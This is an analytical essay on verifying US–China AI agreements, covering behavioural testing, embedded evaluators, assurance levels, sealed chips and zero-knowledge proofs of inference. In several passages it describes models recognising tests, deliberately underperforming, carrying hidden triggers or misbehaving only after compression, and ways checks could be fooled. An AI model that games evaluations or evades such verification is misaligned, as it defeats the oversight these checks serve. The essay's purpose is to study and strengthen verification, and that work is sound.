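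AI models can behave differently when tested, even if nobody intends it. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the main limits of testing a finished model. A government could also cause the difference deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give a model a hidden trigger that no efficient test will find.

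The rule of three cannot correct for any of this, because it accounts only for chance in a fair sample, and a model that behaves well only during tests does not provide one. The closest equivalent to driving the cars on the road would be to examine a random selection of the model's real work. That would expose requests from companies, citizens and government offices, so a state would be much more reluctant to allow it than to lend a model to a laboratory.

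### What a look inside the model adds

Because a model's behaviour may be misleading, testers want to examine how it reaches an answer. The easiest evidence to read is the text that a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. The model may write that it is holding back or that a task looks like a test. But it can also reach a decision without writing down the reason, so text with no sign of misconduct does not prove good conduct. OpenAI has let outside researchers study how reliable this text is. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one question for Apollo's team at OpenAI is whether reasoning about subverting human control would be detectable at all.

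Interpretability research goes further by trying to work out what the numbers inside a running model represent. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested its value in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and search its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The result is encouraging for inspectors, but a rival would be very unwilling to hand over weights and training data. The researchers had also planted the objective, so they could tell the teams that there was something to find.

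Such methods can also help testers judge a clean result. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers identified internal signals in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A verifying state that could do the same could roughly estimate how much a good score depended on the model recognising the test.

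Interpretability specialists now take part in outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four groups, including Goodfire, an interpretability company. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with moderate access to use a model's internals when they look for deliberate underperformance. They reserve comprehensive interpretability work for a higher level of access, which they considered out of reach in January 2026.

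In a dispute between governments, interpretability is at present a source of leads. If a method suggests that a model deliberately underperforms on certain tasks, testers can concentrate on those tasks and may obtain a plain demonstration that both sides understand. They would need one because a pattern in the model's internal numbers would persuade few diplomats by itself. If the method finds nothing suspicious, testers cannot tell how much reassurance to take from the result, because nobody has measured how often these methods would expose something a capable government had tried to conceal.

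### From sending questions to working in the building

A test's value depends heavily on the tester's access. A tester who can only send requests sees what a customer sees. One who can test several versions of a model, with and without its filters, can learn which safeguards prevent harm and what would happen if they failed. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model and study its internals. One who works in the developer's offices can also learn which models exist, how staff use them and which results the company did not publish.

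Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gives two further reasons why tests of a finished model are too narrow. Some of the worst accidents could happen before release, while a company is using the model internally. The risk also often depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and testing the model would not reveal those procedures. Apollo Research adds that such testing could not have caught a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

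Outside evaluators gained much better access to AI companies during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the purpose is to close the gap between what outsiders understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

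This access led METR to a finding that Anthropic had not reached by itself. Anthropic had published a report in August on the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could test that judgement against a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

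According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

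OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Inspectors under a treaty should want the same right, because readers can't judge their findings without knowing what they were forbidden to see.

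Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators. Such laws would at least produce trained evaluators and tested procedures that a later treaty could use.

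A verifying state could not expect conditions this favorable. The companies invited the evaluators, work under the same laws as they do, and gain public trust from a good report. The usual worry is that evaluators will be too friendly, since the company controls their access and sometimes pays them. A rival's inspectors would have no reason to be friendly, but the inspected state would fear them far more. Anthropic withheld evidence because it might speed up other developers, and a government would apply that reasoning much more strictly to an adversary. If evaluators chosen by the developer cannot publish their best evidence, foreign inspectors should expect to be shown much less of it.

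Redactions also increase how much outsiders have to trust the evaluators. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can check the evaluators' judgement and have to trust only their honesty. But two rival governments may not trust even the honesty of a shared inspectorate. Each would want its own experts to see the evidence, and the more experts see it, the more likely a secret is to leak.

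### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how strong a conclusion an audit can support. They also estimate the cost of each level, though with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they would probably miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Requests to several versions of one system and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring faults in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
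| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff, for months | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in places they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, constant monitoring and the right to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
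| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The lower two levels can uncover mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud, because the auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a domestic audit, but not for a state that suspects its rival of cheating, because deception is what that state needs the audit to detect.

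AAL-3 would rule out most deception, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it. In January 2026 they described both levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

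Besides model tests, AAL-4 requires tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of buildings, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. Auditors would therefore also look for hidden hardware and unreported training, as they must to verify any rule on how all of a state's models behave.

On this scale, the arrangements of 2026 fall well short of what a treaty would need. METR's team has more of a presence at Anthropic than AAL-2 requires. But AAL-3 would require someone other than the company to pay the auditors, and an oversight body to receive their reports unredacted. Transluce's visit to OpenAI lasts about as long as an AAL-1 audit, though Transluce may learn more by working on site.

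Any level of assurance also becomes outdated. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that audits of individual models give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest. If a developer changes its product every week and an audit takes three weeks, the result describes a version that is three updates old. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that state the exact version and safeguards they cover and expire after any significant change. Under a treaty, the inspected state would have to announce such changes, and its rival would have to trust the announcements or find a way to check them.

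### What tests can still catch

Despite these limits, tests can produce direct evidence of forbidden behaviour, which chip counts and power meters cannot. They are good at finding common failures. If a model gives forbidden help in 10% of cases, 29 independent requests have a 95% chance of getting it at least once. If a state had not bothered with safeguards, testers could expose that in an afternoon.

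Tests expose careless breaches far more often than deliberate ones. If they find no breach, the verifying state should be much less suspicious of carelessness but barely less suspicious of cheating. Similarly, a search that finds nothing is better evidence against large hidden sites than against small ones.

Tests can still discourage some deliberate cheating by making it more complicated. A government that wanted to pass dishonestly would have to plan the deception and entrust it to engineers, any of whom might later talk. It also could no longer excuse a failure as an accident. Volkswagen's deception turned a breach of pollution limits into a criminal case, and the company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. That threat is weaker between states, because no court can fine a nuclear power for cheating on a test.

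Tests are most informative when the inspected state wants to comply for its own reasons. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a public chatbot to help a terrorist create a pathogen, so each would want to know if its companies' models failed and would have little reason to prepare a model for the test. If the tests found no failures, the rule of three would give a nearly accurate upper limit on the failure rate. Tests would reveal less about compliance with a limit on AI for attacking foreign networks, because the inspected state's own armed forces might want the forbidden ability.

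## Proving that the tested model is the model in use

A good test result for a rival's model provides little assurance if the rival then runs a different one. This problem arises even when the parties are not rivals. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to its customers.

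Testers could directly compare the tested model with the one in use if they had the weights of both, but no government will give a rival a copy of a leading model. The owner can instead publish a hash of the weights file, which identifies the file without revealing it. The hash alone does not show that the test used that file, or that the owner's computers are running it now. Engineers have tried to supply the missing evidence with sealed hardware and mathematical proofs. Nuclear physicists faced a similar problem earlier with warheads.

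### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

American and Russian negotiators limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors could count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, they had not addressed how to verify the warheads themselves, partly because a check might reveal classified information. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a way to verify them, since a state could hand over a fake and keep the real weapon. But a detector good enough to identify a fake also records details of a real weapon's design.

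One solution is an information barrier, a computer that reads the detector and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The computer can check for agreed attributes. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The computer can also compare the object with a template, the stored measurements of a warhead that both sides accept as real. A template check is harder to fool, because a plain lump of plutonium could have all the agreed attributes. But inspectors need to know that the reference warhead was real. They could pick it at random from the warheads on deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm those with fakes.

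Neither side can easily trust the barrier. As Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains, an inspector could use it to steal secrets, and the owner could rig it to accept harmless objects as warheads. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* therefore proposes a method that produces almost no secret data in the first place.

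Their idea resembles a game with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She secretly fills two buckets with just enough marbles to bring each total to 100. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If he finds 100 in both, he learns nothing about how many were in the cups. If the cups held different numbers, Alice could pass only by preparing unequal buckets and guessing how Bob would pair them, which works half the time. Over five rounds, Bob would catch her with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

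For warheads, the method uses neutrons instead of marbles. In the version that Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the owner secretly loads each array of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. The inspector then chooses which array to use with which object. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in the array behind it. If the object is genuine, its image and the negative add up to nearly the same bubble count in every detector, about 5,000. A missing part would show up as a patch of different counts. Chance alone makes the counts vary by about √5,000, or 71, so a difference of less than 1% in a single detector would be too small to distinguish from chance.

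In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston used simulations to show that the method could reliably detect missing material while revealing zero information. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that a team led by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton later made it work physically, using metal cubes in place of warheads. No treaty has adopted it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors counted covered objects on a missile without confirming that they were warheads.

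Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) class the method as template matching. Matching is easier for AI models because inspectors can check whether two files are identical, bit for bit. Inspectors can seal a warhead they have checked, and nobody can duplicate the warhead. But the owner of a model can copy it, alter the copy and run that instead, so inspectors must also check what runs after the test.

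### An audit inside a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three things for a remote party to check: that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches approved software, and that the report was made in response to a fresh random challenge, not replayed from an earlier one.

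*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together. Under a treaty, the two governments would take these roles.

1. The parties agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The TEE starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement that the key is its own. Both parties check the statement.
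3. The developer encrypts the model with that key, and the auditor encrypts the code and questions. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
4. The TEE runs the test, produces one overall score and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, code and questions. It publishes the statement in a public log.
5. Later, users send requests to a TEE that loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the request, the reply, the model and its score.

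The auditor never sees the weights, and if the auditor keeps the questions secret, the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer has to worry that the test code might leak the weights, but a score can carry only a tiny fraction of them. The number of correct answers out of 500 carries at most nine bits of information, while even a small model contains tens of billions of bits. Both sides should still be able to read the code, and Harack and colleagues list open infrastructure with secret test content among the best practices for verification.

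Step 5 would make it harder for an operator to give special answers to a verifying state that tests its public products, because a reply from any other model would fail the check.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, about 100 times slower than its 202 a second on an ordinary GPU. Most of the slowdown came from running the TEE on general-purpose processors. Running the model on such processors without a TEE already cost 21.7 times as much as on the GPU, and the TEE raised this to about 48 times, by their price figures.

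Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs with built-in sealing. At the prototype's speed, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take a month, compared with seven hours on the ordinary GPU and about a day and a half on one with a fivefold overhead. However, they note that the sealed GPUs they considered could not yet protect a model spread over several chips, as all leading models are.

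To save memory, the design allows a developer to test a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that one came from the other. In a treaty, this would be a loophole. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues trained models that behaved well at full precision and badly after compression, so a good score in one form is weak evidence about the other. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's paper by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires the tested code and weights to be verifiably the same as those in training or deployment. This stricter rule could expose a state that submits a weaker model for testing.

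### Proofs that need no sealed chip

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the chip's signature. The developer would publish a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware.

Put simply, the developer rewrites the model so that every step uses whole numbers, and records all the intermediate results in a table. Software turns the table into polynomials that satisfy a certain equation everywhere only if every step was correct. The checker tests the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 10^37 points to choose from, a false computation has at most one chance in 10^31 of passing. The developer also mixes in random numbers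 so that the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights.

In 2024, South and colleagues published an early version that covered whole evaluations. A developer would prove that a model with a given fingerprint had earned a given score, and users could later challenge individual replies. Schnabl and colleagues judged this approach orders of magnitude slower than their own.

The computation needed for proofs has fallen quickly since then. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of weights, and a researcher's note from May, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times the computation needed to run the model. In November Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system for models with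 about 32 billion. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a leading system from 2024 whose timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving speed | Overhead | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights (13 billion at most) | 388 seconds per inference | Not given | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token | 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 72–94 times | Yes |
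| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens a second on one GPU | 41–50 times | No |

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, so Maverick may not be the largest model adapted for such proofs.

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 10,000 test answers of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours, so proving a simple question-and-answer test is feasible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

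Solberg lists several limits of FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far too few for most tests of AI agents. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for the next token in a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so a developer could conceal forbidden help by ending the text just before it. Sable checks every token and the stopping point, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but each proof leaks a little information, and after about 20,000 proofs the checker could reconstruct secret weights.

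Both systems also prove the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with rounded decimals. The two versions often disagree. For one model, Solberg found that Sable's version picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, though Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. A treaty could require a state to run the whole-number version, so that the proofs cover the model in use.

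*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes checking random samples of a model's normal computation and allowing for rounding errors. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Such a check might satisfy a customer who suspects that a company has substituted a cheaper model, but it would not satisfy a state looking for a small, deliberate change. Tightening the limit on skipped computation from 50% to 10% would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song has produced full proofs only for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

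The quickest method also works by sampling. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a check that takes milliseconds, but the developer has to disclose some of the model's weights each time, which a government would be reluctant to do.

Each side would also have to trust the software. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to confirm that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly. The verifying state would worry that an error in the checking program could let a false proof through, while the inspected state would worry that an error in the proving program could leak the weights.

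A state could prove a random sample of its models' replies instead of every one. Suppose it secretly answered 0.1% of requests with another model. A sample of 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these, for which the state could produce no valid proof. One H100 could generate the 3,000 proofs in about eight hours at 1,024 tokens per reply. The state would need to commit to all its replies before the sample was drawn, for example through the hashes that a gateway records at the edge of a data centre. Otherwise it could omit the replies that came from the other model.

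### Who made the chip, and who holds it

Zero-knowledge proofs remain valid no matter who owns the machine. Attestation takes less computation, but it relies on a secret key inside a chip, and the chip's manufacturer or owner might misuse that key.

Neither China nor the United States would readily trust a signature from the other's manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But every additional TEE receives the weights, and a single broken one can leak them. Suppose each of three manufacturers' chips has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that a rival can exploit. There is then a 0.1% chance that all three could give a false result, but a 27% chance that at least one could leak the model.

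Governments could be more confident if they could inspect the chips themselves. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies their inability to do so as the biggest problem with using sealed hardware for such agreements. Baker and colleagues call for openly published, heavily vetted designs for a chip's security features, and for a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its design. They say both still need research, and the makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt the designs.

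Another problem is that the inspected state would keep the machine in its own building, with as much time and equipment as it wanted for tampering. In October 2025, academic researchers reported extracting signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could sign a perfect score for a model that had never taken the test.

Harack and colleagues propose moving the sensitive work to a data centre that both sides have verified, possibly on neutral ground. Each government would inspect the hardware and software and help guard the building. The inspected state would be putting a copy of its model in a building that its rival helps guard, so it would want a veto over anything that leaves. Baker and colleagues would use a small trusted cluster with tamper-proof enclosures, and they list both the cluster and the enclosures among the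 things engineers still have to build.

A shared building would protect the test, but the rival would still serve its users from its own data centres. To check that those data centres run the tested model, inspectors could take a random sample of the replies that users received and re-run them in the shared building with the audited weights. This only works if taps or gateways have recorded the real replies.

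### Re-testing after updates

If a developer changes a single weight, the hash changes, so inspectors would notice every update, but they could not tell from the hash whether the update mattered. The amount of retraining is also a poor guide, since a few examples can be enough to restore a hidden ability.

The safest rule is to repeat the test after every change. Automatic tests are cheap. By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, 10,000 answers from their small model would cost about $6 on an ordinary GPU, $30 with a fivefold overhead, and $290 on their prototype. Long expert audits cannot keep up with weekly updates, so most updates would get only the automatic test.

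Frequent re-testing also gives a developer more chances to get a bad model through by luck. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submitted 100 slightly different versions, each with its own independent chance, would almost certainly get at least one through. Inspectors would therefore have to count failures as well as passes. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE publishes a record when it starts and another when it finishes, so an abandoned attempt would leave a trace in the log.

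The hash must also cover the model's instructions and filters. In Bicakci's design for AI that helps assess grant applications, the scoring rules and prompt template are signed along with the model. Song proposes that the provider commit to the hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing each token. Two customers could then confirm that they were using the same configuration without learning the instructions.

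Tool use is harder to verify. Song's proof would cover the text that a model received from a tool and the text it produced, but it would not show whether the tool's output was true or what happened afterwards. If a model wrote code for an apparently harmless purpose and a program elsewhere used it in an attack, the proof and the model's score would both still be valid.

An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next can also change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by starting every session with empty memory. But an agent that works on a project for months needs its notes, so inspectors would have to treat the notes as part of the system and retest the system as they accumulate.

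### AI inside weapons

A model in an armed drone is much harder to check than one in a data centre. The drone moves, may operate without a connection, and its owner keeps its design secret. Its crew may also load new software before a mission. Harack and colleagues rate the current verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited".

A sealed chip in the drone could sign a record of the model it ran, and the state could release that record later. But inspectors would have to examine the whole drone to know that no second computer could control it. They would again have to check a weapon without learning its design, and this time neutron images would not be enough, because two drones with identical parts can run different software.

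Signed records may be more useful to a state that wants to clear itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court after an accident to show that the audited model was driving. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own target could likewise release the drone's record, along with a signed log of the human order. This evidence would be reliable only if the drone's hardware was, and the accused government would have held that hardware throughout. If the government refused to release the record, its rival would learn little, because armed forces have many reasons for secrecy besides guilt.

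For the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, such records would not routinely confirm that a human took part in each decision.

### Models that nobody submitted

A signed score for one model remains true even if the state has a second model that it never mentioned. Governments could address this by agreeing on a list of permitted models and requiring declared data centres to run nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that such a rule could support a coordinated pause on training, and that compliance could be checked with zero-knowledge proofs or by re-running sampled work.

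Lui adds that inspectors would still need to account for undeclared computation. Suppose a data centre uses 90% of its chips to answer requests with a permitted model and the other 10% to train a forbidden one. The proof for every reply would be valid. Inspectors could discover the training only by noticing that the chips had done more work than the replies required. To do that, they would need the taps, sensors and accounting methods that developers are still testing. Lui also warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking inference alone. Checks on training are probably harder to build, but they would let some training continue under agreed limits.

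*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen, but the verifying state would still have to search for secret sites.

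## Choosing which check to rely on, and in what order

Until better tools exist, any agreement has to rely on checks that can each fail. The main proposals differ over which check to put first, largely because they are based on different views about whether testing can tell a dangerous model from a safe one and how much a short lead in AI is worth.

### Stopping large training runs

Scher and colleagues would first verify that a dangerous system does not exist, because they think nobody can yet judge AI behaviour well enough. Developers still cannot stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in tasks. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so testing at that point would be too late. Under their draft agreement, governments would therefore gather AI chips into monitored sites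 and halt large training runs, but people could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers could reliably make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which might take decades.

They also favor starting soon because they believe large secret state-run AI sites probably do not exist yet, though governments may build some after seeing what advanced AI could do for them. The halt would also have to cover the whole world. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would need perhaps two years if only the United States and China stopped.

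Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Governments would also gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these downsides because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects tests to reveal it in time, could reasonably reject the proposal.

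Even this approach treats behaviour as the real concern. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might let a system go ahead once an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use a limit on training computation as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to set standards for safety cases.

### Testing before wide release

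Baker and colleagues use a more permissive rule as their main example. Developers could train powerful models but could deploy them widely only after agreed tests, such as tests of how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before release. This rule gives little protection against what a government does with a model before release, or with one it never intends to release.

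It could have commercial benefits, however. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it cannot check what buyers do with the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could check this, American companies might sell more chips without undermining the restrictions' security aims.

Harack and colleagues expect that monitoring hardware and a shared data centre could make rules on data centre computations verifiable within a few years. They reached this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that training methods would improve quickly, and that the rules would have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

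They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where armed forces would resist the necessary access. A designer who accepted their assessment would start with data centres and leave weapons for later. Trump and Xi have done the opposite, since their one behavioural commitment, as AsiaOne reported it, concerns military decisions.

### Asking only for a warning

Daley proposes only that each country declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. The proposal includes no cap or test. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with the chip inventories and ask for access to any site where the two did not match.

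The agreement would protect both countries from surprise. Daley thinks they might want this if neither expected a short lead to last, and if the harm from rushing to catch up with a secret project would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But the rule offers little protection against accidents, since a declared model can also escape its developer's control.

A warning is useful only if the country that receives it can respond. Daley suggests that the parties agree on consequences beforehand, such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets. But suspending access works as a threat only if the market is still open, and Udinmwen reported that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies even as the two leaders reached their understanding on military AI.

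### Sending inspectors into the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for new technology. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. AI companies already collect most of this material for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI systems to search it for signs of a breach.

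With this access, inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips or testing models. For example, they could enforce a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision, or a ban on agents starting training runs by themselves. Inspectors would look first at the jobs that used the most computation and check whether those jobs were making new models more capable.

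The obvious objection to inspections is that each country would reveal its most valuable industrial secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak through job changes, hacking and spies, so inspectors would add little. But months of access to a company's code and staff are more useful than a stolen document. Inspectors could also bring home efficient training methods for their government to use at a hidden site, so inspecting declared laboratories could make undeclared ones more dangerous.

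American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, but the warheads were covered and the inspectors did not learn how they worked. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would read the designs, so the comparison with nuclear inspections does not settle the matter either.

Other researchers combine methods so that fewer people need to see the secrets. Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Examples are, in that order, an inspector reading a laboratory's logs, a zero-knowledge proof of which weights produced an answer, and a tap on a data centre's cables. The tap could record a job, a proof or a re-run could check it, and an inspector could investigate any mismatch. Shih and colleagues caution that these mechanisms are at different stages of development and that both countries would have to test them. Their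 paper at least shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a list of methods worth testing.

### Relying on a lead or on threats

Some strategists would rather not depend on a rival's compliance. Anthropic has argued in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander the substantial lead they already have in computing power. Scher and Thiergart accept that a lead might make international agreement unnecessary for a time, if the United States kept strong export controls on chips and protected its model weights very well. It could then regulate its own companies without fearing that others would overtake them.

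*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) combines a lead over rivals with verification. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every leading AI company to admit outside evaluators. He also wants the companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. These steps need not happen strictly in that order. He would slow progress without halting it, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

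Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state which saw a rival nearing dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centres. Fear of sabotage would then discourage anyone from seeking dominance. Whole-lab inspection can be combined with such threats. AI Frontiers credits Hendrycks with suggesting the premise of its inspection plan, and treats export controls and sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses inspectors.

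A state that relies on deterrence instead of a treaty still needs evidence. It cannot sabotage a site that it has not found, and it would have to search without declarations, routine inspections or a right to ask questions. A false alarm could also do more harm, since it could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre rather than the awkward visit that would follow under a treaty.

### One agreement, two breaches

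Suppose the United States and China adopt two rules. The first bans large training runs and any sizeable cluster outside monitored sites, using the limits Scher and colleagues propose. The second allows monitored data centres to run only models that have passed agreed tests, including one that checks whether they help users attack computer networks. Either country could cheat.

A response comes in time only if the rival does not yet have what it wants:

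days to spare = days until the rival has the model − days to detect − days to confirm − days to act

Nobody has measured how quickly a real verification system would detect a breach, so the delays here are assumptions. They are 30 days to confirm a suspicion through questions and a challenge inspection, and another 60 days for a response to take effect.

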